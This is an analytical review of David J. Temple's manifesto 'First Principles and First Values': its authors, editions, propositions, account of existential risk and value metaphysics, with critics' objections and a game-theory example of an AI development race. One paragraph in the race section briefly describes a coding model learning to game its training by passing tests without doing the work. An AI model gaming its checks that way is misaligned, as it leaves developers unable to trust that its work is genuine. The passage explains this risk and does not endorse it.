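# "First Principles and First Values" by David J. Temple: its argument and its reception

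## The book, its authors and its forty-two propositions

*First Principles and First Values* (2024), by David J. Temple, is a philosophical manifesto about the dangers that could end human civilisation. Its subtitle is *Forty-Two Propositions on CosmoErotic Humanism, the Meta-Crisis, and the World to Come*. Marc Gafni and Zak Stein write as "David J. Temple", and Ken Wilber joined them for this volume. Their central claim is that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something nearly as final, is rooted in the loss of a shared belief that value is real. As a remedy they offer their own philosophy, CosmoErotic Humanism, which holds that value and love are basic features of the universe and that human beings take part in their evolution.

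Value realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. The three authors hold an unusually strong version, in which value existed before there was any life. In the preface, which they also published online with Temple's *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"*, they set this view against several rivals. Conservatives, they write, defend a single fixed list of eternal values. Scientific materialists hold that only what physics describes is real, so nothing has value in itself. Postmodern thinkers call all values social constructs. They name one opponent, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and accuse him of treating the postmodern view as settled fact in his bestsellers *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*.

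### Three authors under one name

Gafni is a spiritual teacher and writer with an Oxford doctorate in philosophy. His books include *Your Unique Self*, *A Return to Eros* and the three-volume *Radical Kabbalah*, and his background in Jewish mysticism shows in Temple's frequent use of Hebrew sources. Stein has a Harvard doctorate in the philosophy of education and studies how people's thinking develops and how to measure that development. He wrote *Education in a Time Between Worlds*, and the first of the forty-two propositions opens with the phrase "a time between worlds". Wilber, the best known of the three, has written more than twenty-five books and created Integral Theory, which the other two build on.

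The authors give their real names alongside the pseudonym. They describe it as a way to keep writing jointly, with Gafni and Stein as the two main writers and any other contributors named in each new volume. In the preface they list possible partners, including the futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard, the systems theorist Ervin László and John P. Mackey, a co-founder of Whole Foods. The foreword to the Belgian edition, Temple's *Homo Amor Manifesto* (2025), also justifies the arrangement by comparing it to the collective authorship of the Vedas and the Zohar. Because of the shared name, readers cannot tell which author is responsible for which proposition. The three speak in their own voices on their podcast, *Conversations with David J. Temple* (2026), but in its notes they ask anyone who uses the material to cite Temple.

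The text comes from the internal writings of the Center for World Philosophy and Religion, a think tank that Gafni and Stein lead and that they founded with Wilber. Its stated mission is to change culture in response to catastrophic and existential risk. The Center has had earlier names. According to SourceWatch's *Center for World Spirituality*, Gafni, Wilber, Sally Kempton and Mariana Caplan founded a think tank of that name in 2010, which later became the Center for Integral Wisdom. *CosmoErotic Humanism*, a short paper by Gafni and Stein, still uses the second name for the organisation producing these books. The 2024 edition of the manifesto was also published in-house, under the imprint World Philosophy and Religion Press.

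### Integral Theory, perennial philosophy and the meta-crisis

Integral Theory is Wilber's attempt to fit science, psychology and spirituality into one developmental framework. One of its basic concepts is the holon, a thing that is whole in itself and also part of a larger whole. Atoms are parts of molecules, molecules of cells, and cells of animals. Wilber arranges holons in a rising sequence from matter through life to mind, and he holds that each has an interior, some form of feeling or awareness, as well as the exterior that science measures. He also believes that cultures develop, that premodern religion, modern science and postmodern criticism each got something right, and that a mature worldview would combine them.

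All of this reappears in Temple's book. Rufus Pollock, writing from the standpoint of a project with similar aims, remarks in his notes *First Principles and First Values* on "the repetition of classic Wilber" in the chapters on modern culture. In their paper, however, Gafni and Stein treat Integral Theory as one of eight "metatheories" that their philosophy, CosmoErotic Humanism, is supposed to organise, and do not present their philosophy as a branch of it. The other metatheories include Gafni's theory of the "Unique Self" and Hubbard's "Conscious Evolution".

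The older tradition is perennial philosophy, the view that the world's religions share a core of truth. Aldous Huxley popularized it in the 1940s with his anthology *The Perennial Philosophy*, and Temple draws on his summary of its minimum content. Roughly, Huxley holds that there is a divine ground of all things, both beyond the world and within it. He says that human beings can know this ground and become one with it, and that doing so is the purpose of life. To achieve this, they must follow a way, which he calls Tao or Dharma, and the more there is of the self, the less there is of God. Like Temple's own theory, Huxley's summary is mostly a description of reality, and its guidance on how to live follows from that description.

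Hermitary's *Finding values* repeats a long-standing complaint against perennialism, that compilers such as Huxley abstract from wisdom literature an agreement that no particular culture displays. Temple objects instead that the older perennialists left out democracy, universal human rights, sexuality and the feminine, among other things. Temple therefore proposes an "evolving perennialism", in which the great traditions share a core of true values that are eternal and yet develop.

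The authors borrowed the term "meta-crisis" and use it for "cascading and interrelated crises across all major sectors of civilization": ecological breakdown, nuclear and biological weapons, artificial intelligence, psychological warfare and the decay of politics. The prefix adds the idea that these crises are linked and share causes, so solving them one at a time will fail. The authors argue that civilisation has been heading here "since the first plow", and they do not blame human wickedness. They call the result "a crisis of maturation", by which they mean that technological power has outgrown wisdom about what to do with it.

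### Editions, and a book with nearly the same name

A review draft, already in forty-two propositions, circulated in spring 2023 under the title *First Principles and First Values of Evolving Perennialism*. The web page *cosmoerotic humanism*, which quotes from the draft, describes it as an 82-page abridged version of the later book. The authors had the longer text by October 2023, the date on its preface, and the 296-page paperback came out in 2024. The published title includes the meta-crisis but no longer mentions perennialism.

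In April 2025 the Belgian publisher Pelckmans republished the book, still in English, as Temple's *Homo Amor Manifesto*. *Homo amor* is the authors' name for the new kind of human being, and of humanity, that they hope will follow *Homo sapiens*. This edition adds a new foreword but keeps the old preface, including its reference to the list of principles on pages 168–170. The list begins a few pages later in this edition, so page references differ between the two editions.

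Another book titled *First Principles and First Values* (Gafni, 2025) is easy to buy by mistake. Gafni published it under his own name with Integral Wisdom Publishing. It sets out much the same diagnosis as Temple's book, and its listing gives the same page count. Readers can tell the two apart by the subtitle. Goodreads gives Gafni's as *From Existential Risk to Evolutionary Love: a New Story of Value for Humanity* and places the book in a series called One Mountain Oral Essays.

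### The forty-two propositions

Each proposition is the title of a short chapter of two to fourteen pages. The authors call the propositions "telegraphic", and not all of them are propositions in the logical sense. Many make claims ("There Have Been Four Big Bangs"), others are calls to action ("We Must Recover and Renew the Eye of Value"), and eight are headings like "The First Principle and First Value of Harmony", whose claims appear only in the chapter text. The table of contents does not divide the propositions into parts, but they fall fairly naturally into six groups.

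Propositions 1 to 9 deal with risk and its causes. They form the longest group, at 56 pages in the Belgian edition. The authors distinguish two "shocks of existence": the ancient discovery that each person dies, and the recent discovery that humanity could kill itself. They then list seven links between the collapse of value and rising risk, and trace all of this to what they call a global intimacy disorder, an alienation between people, institutions and ways of knowing.

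Propositions 10 to 14 deal with story and cosmic evolution. Temple maintains that story is a basic constituent of reality, like time and space, and that the history of the universe has "plotlines". Temple's four Big Bangs are the beginnings of matter, life, mind and, still to come, *Homo amor*. In Temple's account, the plotlines become aware of themselves in human beings, who can therefore choose whether to continue them.

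Propositions 15 to 22 cover cultural history. The authors argue that modern societies relied on eight moral assumptions that they seldom stated, including that choices matter, that it is good to love, and that fairness is important. Temple calls these "common-sense sacred axioms". The authors claim that postmodern criticism then dissolved them, and offer three anecdotes from American schools in support. They conclude that a culture now needs explicit principles because the unspoken axioms have failed.

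Propositions 23 to 31 set out the First Principles and First Values, patterns meant both to organise the universe and to tell us what is good. Proposition 23 lists them, and the other eight propositions each discuss one, such as uniqueness, intimacy or freedom. The Substack essay *First Principles and First Values*, a sympathetic reader's overview, counts eleven principles, each with an equation. The treatment is thin, with only a few pages each for eight of them, and the essay's writer had hoped for more. Of the other three, story has its own earlier chapter, while personhood and integrity have none.

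Propositions 32 to 40 concern what sort of thing these principles are and how anyone could know them. Temple addresses the problem of evil and the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deducing what ought to be from what is. Temple also explains anthro-ontology, the book's method of finding out what is valuable by examining and clarifying inner experience. Philosophers will want to read this group most closely, but it comes after some 150 pages that rely on its results.

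The last two propositions return to the danger. Proposition 41 describes TechnoFeudalism, the future the authors expect by default, in which a few people use digital technology to control the many. Proposition 42 presents CosmoErotic Humanism as the response.

Lists of the propositions online do not match this order. Frank Visser, the best-known critic of Wilber's circle, appended one to *A Philosophical Assessment of the 42 Propositions*, an essay he wrote with ChatGPT. His list follows the draft or sources reflecting it. It puts the global intimacy disorder at number 12, rather than 8 as in the published book, and its number 39 concerns a "hidden alignment" between surveillance capitalism and its critics, which has no proposition of its own in print. Visser found the full draft only after publishing his essay, so his list may not be reliable even for the draft. The printed table of contents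 is the safer source for quoting a proposition by number.

### Arguments left for later

In the preface, the authors write, "We are not making our full arguments here". Those will come in "longer forthcoming volumes", while this book is for "putting it all on the table" so that nobody will mistake their position. They invite readers to skip around the propositions, beginning with the ones that "elicit the most desire". Gafni and Stein's paper describes plans for a "Great Library" that includes *The Universe: A Love Story*, *The Intimate Universe* and a twelve-volume *Phenomenology of Eros*.

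It would be unfair, then, to treat every gap in the reasoning as a refutation of the philosophy. But the authors are not consistent about what they have postponed. They also write that the propositions "begin to demonstrate" that value is intrinsic to the universe, and in the introduction they describe the rest of the book as "justification and elaboration". Yet in the chapter on proposition 5, as Pollock quotes it, they say the First Principles and First Values are "not conclusions of philosophical argument subject to refutation" but premises, which everyone can find by looking within. A critic can wait for arguments that are merely late. But if the principles are premises that no argument could overturn, a later volume might explain them better or show what follows from them but could not prove them, and the case for them would depend on whether people who look within really find the same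 things.

The delay also fits poorly with the book's urgency. Temple wants the claim that value and consciousness are fundamental to become "the dominant view" in world culture, and warns that without it life as we know it will probably end within two generations. That is a lot to ask when the supporting arguments are still to come. A reader can reasonably hold the historical and political claims to the usual standards now, since the authors argue for them, and treat the metaphysics as a hypothesis they have yet to defend.

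According to the podcast notes from May 2026, the formal statements were still to come in future volumes. Gafni says in one episode that Temple's next book will be about anthro-ontology. He had brought about fifty formulations of what value is to the recording, and he joked that Stein wanted to know when the list would get down to five or ten.

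## How the book explains existential risk and what it proposes

Temple reasons backwards about risk, from feared disasters to a cause in culture. *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"* describes two ways humanity could end, the "death of humanity" and the "death of our humanity". The first is extinction, and the second is survival in a controlled, degraded form of life in which people no longer make real choices.

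In the chapter on proposition 4, as Pollock quotes it, Temple distinguishes catastrophic risks, which kill large populations, from existential risks, after which "nothing human survives". The second death fits this definition only if people without freedom no longer count as fully human, which Temple seems to believe. The second death matters to Temple because some protections against extinction could cause it. A government that watched everyone closely enough to stop anyone from building a plague virus might save the species and still produce the life without freedom that Temple fears.

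### The two generator functions

A "generator function" is a cause that produces many different risks at once. Pollock thinks "source" would do just as well.

The first is the story of success that, according to Temple, dominates global culture: people and countries measure their worth by winning against others. The authors argue that this story leads to an economy that treats the planet as raw material, to growth that cannot continue, and to situations in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off. In a tragedy of the commons, for example, each fishing fleet takes a little more until no fish are left. In an arms race, each country builds weapons because the others might. The authors also mistakenly write that humanity has nearly exhausted resources that took "hundreds of billions of years" to develop on Earth, which is about 4.5 billion years old.

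The second generator function is fragility. Temple contrasts complex systems, such as a human body or a rainforest, whose parts organise and repair themselves, with complicated ones, such as an aeroplane or a financial instrument, whose parts cannot. Temple thinks global civilisation has become complicated, because its parts depend heavily on one another but do not respond to one another's damage, and sees early signs of this in the energy crises of the 1970s, electricity grid failures and the recent pandemic.

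Pollock suspects that "complicated systems are fragile" is almost a tautology, and he is largely right. If "complicated" means unable to self-repair, the sentence is true by definition. The claim that civilisation is complicated in this sense could still be false, since buyers often find new suppliers after a disaster without anyone directing them. The contrast between complicated and complex systems also makes complex ones look safer than they are. The biosphere is a clear example of a self-organising system, yet Temple warns that it may pass tipping points within a generation or so and fall into a "death spiral" of dead oceans and spreading deserts.

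### The global intimacy disorder

The book attributes both patterns to what it calls the global intimacy disorder. Intimacy here means, roughly, that parts share an identity while staying distinct. When the parts of a society feel no pull toward one another, they compete to win, and this competition produces fragile systems. The two generator functions are therefore stages in one sequence that begins with alienation.

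Proposition 9 lists thirteen forms of this alienation. One is the separation of the humanities from science and engineering, so that the people who build powerful technologies rarely work with the people who study what is worth having. Another is a broken "information ecology", in which the public can no longer work out together what is going on. A third is externalities, which are costs that a business imposes on others, such as pollution. The last is the gap between the elite and the masses. Temple expects this gap to become a global caste system, in which technology gives a tiny elite better minds, better bodies and longer lives. Pollock finds the tone too high-pitched here, since inequality has risen and fallen before and some groups have always outlived others.

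The first two entries on the list, win/lose metrics and the dominance of complicated systems, are also just the generator functions again, so they cannot count as separate evidence of an underlying disorder. The tenth entry, alienation from the "field of value", makes the loss of value a symptom of the disorder, although elsewhere the authors treat it as the origin of the whole crisis. They could reply that the loss of value and the intimacy disorder are the same thing, because shared value is part of what they mean by intimacy, but then neither could explain the other. In an October 2025 episode of Temple's podcast, Gafni and Stein trace the intimacy disorder itself to a breakdown of attention.

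### Seven links between value and risk

Proposition 6 connects the collapse of value to rising risk. Its chapter takes eight pages in the Belgian edition, or little more than a page for each link. In Pollock's excerpts, the links run as follows:

1. The world cannot coordinate without a universal grammar of value, meaning basic values that everyone shares and each culture expresses in its own way.
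2. People cannot make sense of events together unless they agree on at least a few First Principles and First Values.
3. An open society falls apart once its public culture no longer has value at its centre.
4. Polarisation grows out of control where people have no shared Story of Value.
5. Only higher shared values can restrain win/lose rivalry.
6. Complicated systems take over in the absence of a shared story.
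7. Societies cannot find the political will to meet global challenges without a universal grammar of value, set in a Story of Value.

*First Principles and First Values* argues for the first link in steps. Every major risk is global, so local responses will fail. A global response requires coordination, coordination requires coherence among worldviews, and coherence requires shared First Principles and First Values. The book adds that principles alone do not move people to act, so the seventh link also requires a story.

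Nearly all of these claims take the form "no X without Y", so one clear case of X without Y refutes the claim as written. The weaker claim that shared values make cooperation more likely would be much easier to defend, but it would not show that humanity needs a new metaphysics to survive.

### Why the authors start with worldviews

Temple divides society into three layers: superstructure (its worldviews, stories and values), social structure (its laws, contracts, business models and governments) and infrastructure (its technology and built environment). The authors grant that each layer shapes the others, but they call superstructure the "root cause of society's formation" and conclude that the most effective way to change a society is to change the story it lives by. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 314*, Gafni likewise says that reforms to infrastructure and social structure matter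 but will not be enough without a new story of value.

Temple credits the model to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and takes its vocabulary from the anthropologist Marvin Harris. Harris, however, held nearly the opposite view, that the way a society feeds and reproduces itself mostly determines its institutions and beliefs. Temple needs a reason to reverse that order, but parts of the introduction support Harris's view. Temple writes that technologies and social change "moved the center of culture outside the Field of Value", and traces the present crisis back to the first plough. In both cases material change comes first and the worldview follows. If material change shapes worldviews in this way, a new story could still be useful, but it is less likely to be enough.

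### Weapons, social control and TechnoFeudalism

The introduction names nuclear weapons, synthetic biotechnology and "exponential computation" as technologies that could destroy all complex life. Nuclear weapons are fairly easy to track and count, but Temple thinks the present is more dangerous than the Cold War because AI, drones and psychological warfare are hard to detect and can be used by groups other than states. Temple also blames win/lose rivalry for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it.

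The book also treats AI as a means of social control. According to Temple, a small number of people are perfecting ways to predict and steer everyone else's behaviour, and so to replace politics with management. Temple calls this TechnoFeudalism in proposition 41 and sees it as the main route to the death of our humanity.

On Jim Rutt's show, Stein traces this ambition to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the computer scientist Alex Pentland. Stein says both believe that one could engineer a society as precisely as a chemical reaction. He asks how anyone who thinks the universe is meaningless could object to such a project. Rutt, who has studied complex systems for years, rejects it because nobody can calculate what such systems will do, and he thinks it is probably an ethical mistake as well. Yet he believes that people create value and doubts that it is built into the universe. So someone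 can oppose TechnoFeudalism without accepting Temple's metaphysics. Rutt's argument about prediction is not very reassuring, though, since a government can do great harm with crude methods of control.

### The follow-up, "Exit the Silicon Maze"

A further volume under Temple's name is supposed to develop this part of the argument. It is titled *Reconstructing Value & Preserving Human Freedom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with the subtitle "Exit the Silicon Maze, Vol. 1". Rutt had prepared eighteen pages of notes on the text by the time he recorded his episode, but the conversation turned to metaphysics and he postponed discussing the book. The notes to Temple's podcast still listed it as forthcoming on 16 January 2026, and it is unclear whether it has come out since.

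Several podcast episodes that draw on the manuscript suggest it will add a right to attention and the idea of "anti-value". Gafni and Stein argue that rights protect what people desire once they have clarified their desires, and that new technology creates a need for new rights. On this view, a company that designs an app to capture attention violates something of basic value as well as wasting the user's time. Their idea of anti-value is that when a society loses its shared sense of value, the result is a predatory nihilism rather than a neutral gap. They cite rising suicide rates and declining social trust, but both trends have many possible causes, so they are weak evidence for a single force behind them.

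Gafni published a book of his own in 2025, *Value Is a Feeling and Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Feel*. Its subtitle includes "Not the Death of Humanity but the Death of Our Humanity", which suggests that he sees control, more than extinction, as the main danger from AI.

### A race between two AI developers

An example makes the whole chain easier to judge. Suppose two companies, A and B, are building the same powerful AI system, and each can test it carefully or rush it out. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

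| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain a point by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had.

In Temple's terms, the companies rush because success means coming first, which is the first generator function. They release poorly tested systems into banks, hospitals and power grids that cannot repair themselves, which is the second. Each company sees the others only as rivals, which is the intimacy disorder. Nobody stops them because the companies, their governments and the public share no account of what AI is for, so they cannot agree on what the tests show or find the will to impose a delay. The race might end in extinction, or the winner might use its system to control everyone else. In a talk quoted on the page *cosmoerotic humanism*, the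 authors make much the same argument about weapons, saying that each side has to build what the others might build.

A shared Story of Value could change the outcome by changing what the companies want. Suppose each company adds the other's result to its own, weighted by *w*. If B is careful, A now gets 3 + 3*w* from being careful and 4 + *w* from rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 + 4*w* from being careful and 2 + 2*w* from rushing. In both cases, being careful is the better choice once *w* is above one half, so each company must value the other's result more than half as much as its own, but not necessarily equally.

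A regulator can produce the same result without changing anybody's values, since a reliable fine worth more than one point also makes rushing a bad choice. The fine has an advantage if one company doesn't care about the story, because without a fine that company will still rush and leave its careful rival with the worst result in the table. But a fine requires an authority that can collect it, and rival states often have no such authority above them. Temple's argument is strongest here, because governments have to want an agreement before they can enforce it.

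The table also shows that "zero-sum", a word the authors use often, is wrong here. In a zero-sum contest one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two sides have no better outcome to agree on. Races are dangerous because both sides can lose. The authors would do better to argue that people mistake races for zero-sum contests. Even then, good values may not be enough. Two companies could both sincerely want AI to serve humanity, and each could still rush because it trusts itself more than its rival.

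Of the AI risks, a Story of Value could most plausibly reduce racing and deliberate misuse, because both depend on what people want. It would do much less to stop a model from learning to game its training. Developers train a model partly by scoring its work and reinforcing whatever scores well. If they reward a coding model for passing tests, it may learn to write code that passes them without doing the job. This could happen even if the developers agreed completely about what is valuable, because the score measures their aim imperfectly.

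In a May 2026 episode of Temple's podcast, Gafni and Stein discuss the need to tell value from its "counterfeit forms", which they admit is not simple. They have human desires in mind, but a high score for bad work is a counterfeit in much the same sense. Detecting it takes better tests and ways of inspecting the model. A shared story could help indirectly by giving companies a reason to spend time developing these.

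### *Homo amor* and the crossing

Temple wants a "crossing" from *Homo sapiens* to *Homo amor* in place of the default future. The term comes from Hebrew tradition. "Hebrew" comes from a root meaning to cross, and in the old texts Abraham stands on one side of the river with the whole world on the other. The same root gives the word for the past, so Temple reads Abraham as someone who leaves the past behind for a future nobody has seen yet, and as an early example of *Homo amor*.

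Despite the Latin name, *First Principles and First Values* describes *Homo amor* mainly as a change in culture and self-understanding, in which people come to see evolution as unfinished and themselves as responsible for what happens next. According to the book, the shock of realising that humanity could destroy itself may lead either to dystopia or to *Homo amor*, and the second path is much harder.

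*First Principles and First Values* rejects a uniform world order, arguing that it would invite totalitarianism. It proposes global federations of strong, distinct nations and religions, which it compares to an orchestra in which each instrument keeps its own sound. The model follows from the book's idea of intimacy, in which members share an identity without merging. It also answers the suspicion that a universal story must erase local cultures. However, the introduction has little on how such a federation would work, and does not explain who would belong, how members would vote or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Pollock asks how people would settle conflicts over value, a question that a federation of religions would face immediately.

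### Ozone rules, old conflicts and liberal procedures

Pollock's counterexample to the first link is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states without a shared metaphysics agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Temple could answer that the common-sense sacred axioms still held at the time, but the same states extended the treaty to another group of gases in 2016, long after postmodern criticism had supposedly undermined those axioms. A better reply is that ozone was an easier case than AI or climate change because there were few producers and affordable substitutes. That reply is reasonable, but making it means giving up the claim that global coordination is impossible without a universal grammar of value.

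Pollock also points out that collective action problems are far older than modern culture. Hunter-gatherers drove large animals to extinction, and ancient Mesopotamians damaged their land. Medieval kings were as violent as any modern ruler but had no nuclear weapons. He blames lasting human tendencies such as greed, institutions that worsen those tendencies, and a huge increase in population and technical power.

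The authors can accept much of this, since they also trace the crisis back to the beginnings of farming. In the May 2026 podcast, Stein traces it back further, to when humans began to override natural selection with their own choices. Gafni also gave a reply about conflict on The Jim Rutt Show. He says human groups have always fought outsiders but have also always cared for insiders, so the task is to widen the group until it includes everyone.

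That answer is attractive, but it changes the diagnosis. Temple describes a culture that is sceptical of value at its core as new in history. If groups that firmly believed in value fought one another for thousands of years, the loss of that belief cannot be the main cause of rivalry. The problem would instead be that people's loyalties were too narrow. A society can be certain that its values are real and still care only about its own members.

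In *The Forty-Two Axioms of Inflation*, Visser draws on political theory to object that plural societies hold together through procedures such as elections, courts and negotiation, and that their citizens do not need a common story about the cosmos. His earlier essay makes the milder objection that the need for shared metaphysics may be real, but the book has yet to defend it. The third link contains the start of a defence. People accept a court's verdict or a lost election only if they already care about fairness, so procedures depend on values that they cannot create.

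This reply is good, but it shows only that citizens need to share some moral commitments, not that they must agree on where those commitments come from. A Christian, a Buddhist and an atheist can all respect an election result for different reasons. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, which rejected each other's worldviews, signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons because both wanted to survive.

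## The theory that value is built into the universe

Temple thinks it matters where shared moral commitments come from. In the introduction to the published book, Temple writes that value must be real, because otherwise a new Story of Value would be a fiction that someone had to impose on everyone else. Temple makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is value realism, and the second is that value existed before life, which arose in pursuit of it.

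A person can accept that values are more than human inventions and still deny that value is built into the universe. Suppose that pain became bad when the first animal felt it. Torture would then be wrong even if everyone approved of it, but nothing would have been good or bad in the billions of years before there were animals. Temple therefore needs a further argument for the second claim.

The book adds value and consciousness to the usual list of fundamental things, such as time, space, matter and energy. Its two main authors, Stein and Gafni, go further in a long discussion that Segall (2025) records in *Infinite Intimate*. Segall is a process philosopher who follows Alfred North Whitehead in thinking that everything in the world has some degree of feeling. Stein tells him that value is probably more basic than consciousness, since a mind is aware of what matters to it, and Gafni places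 value "underneath time and space".

### Harari's crusader and the lost axioms

Temple illustrates the opposing view with two English boys, in a passage that Pollock quotes from proposition 11. One goes to the Middle East to kill Muslims in the Crusades. The other goes there seven hundred years later to help Syrian refugees with Amnesty International. According to Temple, Harari sees no essential difference between them because each acts on a story that people made up, and Harari's proof that people made these stories up is that they keep changing.

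That would be a poor proof, since beliefs about the planets also changed while the planets were there all along. But "First Principles and First Values" barely argues the point in this passage. It states that Harari is wrong and turns to a greater concern, that politicians and technology leaders endorse his books. Most readers will agree that helping refugees is better than slaughter. This supports value realism but not the claim that value existed before life, since the two boys would differ just as much if value had begun with creatures that can suffer.

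Temple's history of how the opposing view won starts with religions that put value at the centre of life, each convinced that it had the clearest access to value's source. Modern societies loosened that religious foundation but kept eight "common-sense sacred axioms". Three concern choice, love and fairness. The others are that some choices are better than others, that one's life has meaning, that sacrifice is a virtue and selfishness is not, that effort is rewarded and laziness is a vice, and that people can change themselves for the better. In Temple's view, postmodern critics then rightly attacked outdated ideas of value but went too far by rejecting value altogether.

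The three school anecdotes are meant to show the damage. A retired teacher from Exeter, an elite American boarding school, recalled arriving to teach the good, the true and the beautiful, and leaving a school where nobody thought these were real. One of the authors asked about 150 Exeter students to imagine a doctor stranded for life with an injured woman whom the doctor detests. Most said that nobody could formulate an obligation for the doctor to heal and feed her. At the Bronx High School of Science, most students refused to say that Hitler was bad and Mother Teresa good.

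According to "First Principles and First Values", the Exeter students rejected a cosmic obligation "rooted in any sort of objective moral principle". A student can doubt that such a principle exists and still feed the woman. The answers show what clever teenagers will say to a visiting lecturer about the foundations of morality, not how they would behave. They also can't show a decline without answers from an earlier generation for comparison.

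### Four Big Bangs and a universe with a plot

Temple's alternative to the postmodern view is a history of the universe in four Big Bangs, from matter to *Homo amor*. The overview on the Substack *Pattern and Process* compares this with a scheme by the psychologist Gregg Henriques, whose fourth level is culture. Culture already exists, whereas the fourth Big Bang, unlike the first three, is something Temple hopes will happen.

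The "plotlines" of this history appear from the outside as growing complexity, from atoms to single cells to animals to people. Temple says they are a kind of yearning when seen from the inside. Temple means that people perceive story, as they perceive time and space, and do not merely invent it. This does not imply a belief that quarks tell stories. *On Eros, Value and ErosValue* (Temple, 2026) adds that the "Field of Value" is an "involutionary given", meaning roughly that it was in place before evolution began and shaped the universe from the start.

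The comparison with time and space is hard to sustain. People with good clocks agree on how long a chemical reaction takes, and physicists have to include time, but not a plot, when they predict how it will go. One could also tell the same cosmic history as a tragedy in which the stars burn out and the usable energy runs out. Pollock likes the idea of a cosmic story, but he asks how anyone would know they were sensing its real arc, or settle a disagreement about it.

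Visser objects that *First Principles and First Values* assumes a direction in evolution without defending it. Bacteria and parasites still thrive, and extinction is common. He is right that biologists explain all this without any drive toward love. The most complex organisms today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but this doesn't require a drive either. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even random change would have produced some more complex forms.

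Stein's argument to Segall for direction is that what lasts in the universe is what the universe values, so natural selection reveals its appetite. By this standard, the universe values tapeworms, and it valued smallpox until people eradicated it. Stein needs another argument unless "valued by the universe" only means "still here", in which case the claim is true by definition and gives no guidance on how to live.

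### The list of principles

Proposition 23 divides the First Principles and First Values into two orders. The first-order principles are very general features that Temple thinks any adequate account of reality must include. The *Pattern and Process* overview lists them as perspective-taking, time and eternity, the hidden and the revealed, wholes and parts, interiors and exteriors, polarity and paradox, and better and worse values. By including the last item, Temple assumes that some values are better than others instead of deriving that claim.

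The eleven second-order principles are uniqueness, Eros, intimacy, desire, relationship, evolution, harmony, personhood, freedom, story and integrity. Temple calls the list partial. Eros is a drive toward deeper contact and greater wholeness. Temple combines it with value in a single word, "ErosValue", and says that all other values express it.

*A Threefold Cosmological Critique*, a later essay by the overview's writer, questions whether these principles are separate. Eros appears in the equations for four of the others, and intimacy, relationship and harmony look like aspects of one process. The writer asks for cases where one is present without the rest. Two feuding neighbours are such a case in the ordinary sense of the words, since they have a relationship but no harmony. The overlap may also be deliberate, because Temple's introduction mentions the "inter-inclusion" of all the principles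 as a topic for later discussion. But if each principle contains the others, the list offers little help when two of them conflict, as freedom and intimacy often do.

### Intimacy in a water molecule and a company

Of the equations, Temple explains the one for intimacy most fully:

Intimacy = Shared Identity x [Relative] Otherness x Mutuality (Recognition + Feeling + Value + Purpose)

Temple denies that the formula is mathematics and calls the equations "suggestive", so they are not meant to take numbers. The operations still have meaning. A product is zero if any of its factors is zero, so the formula allows no intimacy between things that have nothing in common, or between things that have merged completely. The formula adds the four kinds of mutuality together, so two people who recognise each other and feel each other's feelings have some intimacy, but Temple says they lack the full kind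 until they also share values and a purpose.

Temple applies the equation to both chemicals and organisations. The table below checks each term against ordinary chemistry and ordinary working life.

| Term | Water molecule | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Literal: two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom form one thing with new properties | Literal: employees see themselves as members of one firm |
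| Relative otherness | Literal: the three nuclei stay distinct, and an electric current can split water into hydrogen and oxygen | Literal: people and departments keep their own tasks |
| Recognition | Needs an inner side: chemists find only that atoms bond selectively | Literal between people |
| Feeling | Needs an inner side: chemists find only electrical attraction | Literal between people |
| Value | Needs an inner side: the nearest chemical fact is that the bonded atoms have less energy | Literal if employees care about the same things |
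| Purpose | Needs an inner side, unless it only means what water can do | Literal: people work toward a common goal |

A materialist could accept everything in the company column, because the people in a department have feelings, even if the department itself does not. In the water column, the first two terms hold literally, but all of mutuality depends on the premise that matter has an inner side. Mutuality multiplies the other terms, so the equation gives a water molecule with no inner side zero intimacy. The equation therefore can't be evidence that atoms have inner lives, because it applies to atoms only if they do.

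Temple calls this premise "pan-interiority". It is related to panpsychism, the view that mind or experience is present throughout nature, which serious philosophers have defended. But a panpsychist can believe that particles have faint experience without believing that they recognise one another or share, in Temple's words, a "field of meaning and concern". Gafni tells Segall that he and his colleagues have applied the equation in about 450 ways. The number is less impressive than it sounds, because "purpose" can mean a goal in one case and a chemical capacity in another.

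The introduction also contains a mistake about physics. Temple writes that atoms formed "contrary to the ostensible second law of thermodynamics", the law that disorder tends to increase. But the law allows order to grow in one place, without any extra drive toward wholeness, if disorder grows by more elsewhere. When hydrogen burns to form water, for instance, the heat given off increases disorder in the surroundings.

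"First Principles and First Values" uses Proposition 33 to answer the objection that it describes atoms as little people. The proposition holds that each principle is both continuous and discontinuous across matter, life and mind, with harmony and Eros as examples. The introduction makes the same point about intimacy, which runs through all of nature but differs greatly between cells and people. This answers the crudest version of the objection, but it also weakens the theory, because the less an atom's "feeling" resembles human feeling, the less it can show about how people should treat one another.

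### Anthro-ontology and the eye of value

Chemistry can prove little here, so Temple needs another way of knowing about value and offers anthro-ontology. Proposition 36, as Pollock quotes it, contrasts the method's inward search with natural law, the tradition that derives moral rules from the order of nature. According to the table of contents of the Belgian edition, Temple distinguishes three ways of clarifying inner experience: common sense, contemplation and transfiguration.

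The published book also sets out seven steps that, according to the *Pattern and Process* overview, lead from a common-sense intuition to the case that a principle is universal. A person begins with deep introspection and only afterwards looks for parallels in other cultures and evidence from biology. The overview's writer finds this order too confining and thinks other routes could reach the same truths. The order also risks bias, since someone who has already found an answer through introspection will tend to notice the cultures and animals that confirm it.

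Temple calls the capacity this method develops the "eye of value". One can compare it to a musician's ear, which picks up a flat note that an untrained listener misses. But a musician who doubts her ear can check the note with an electronic tuner, and it is unclear how someone could check a perception of value.

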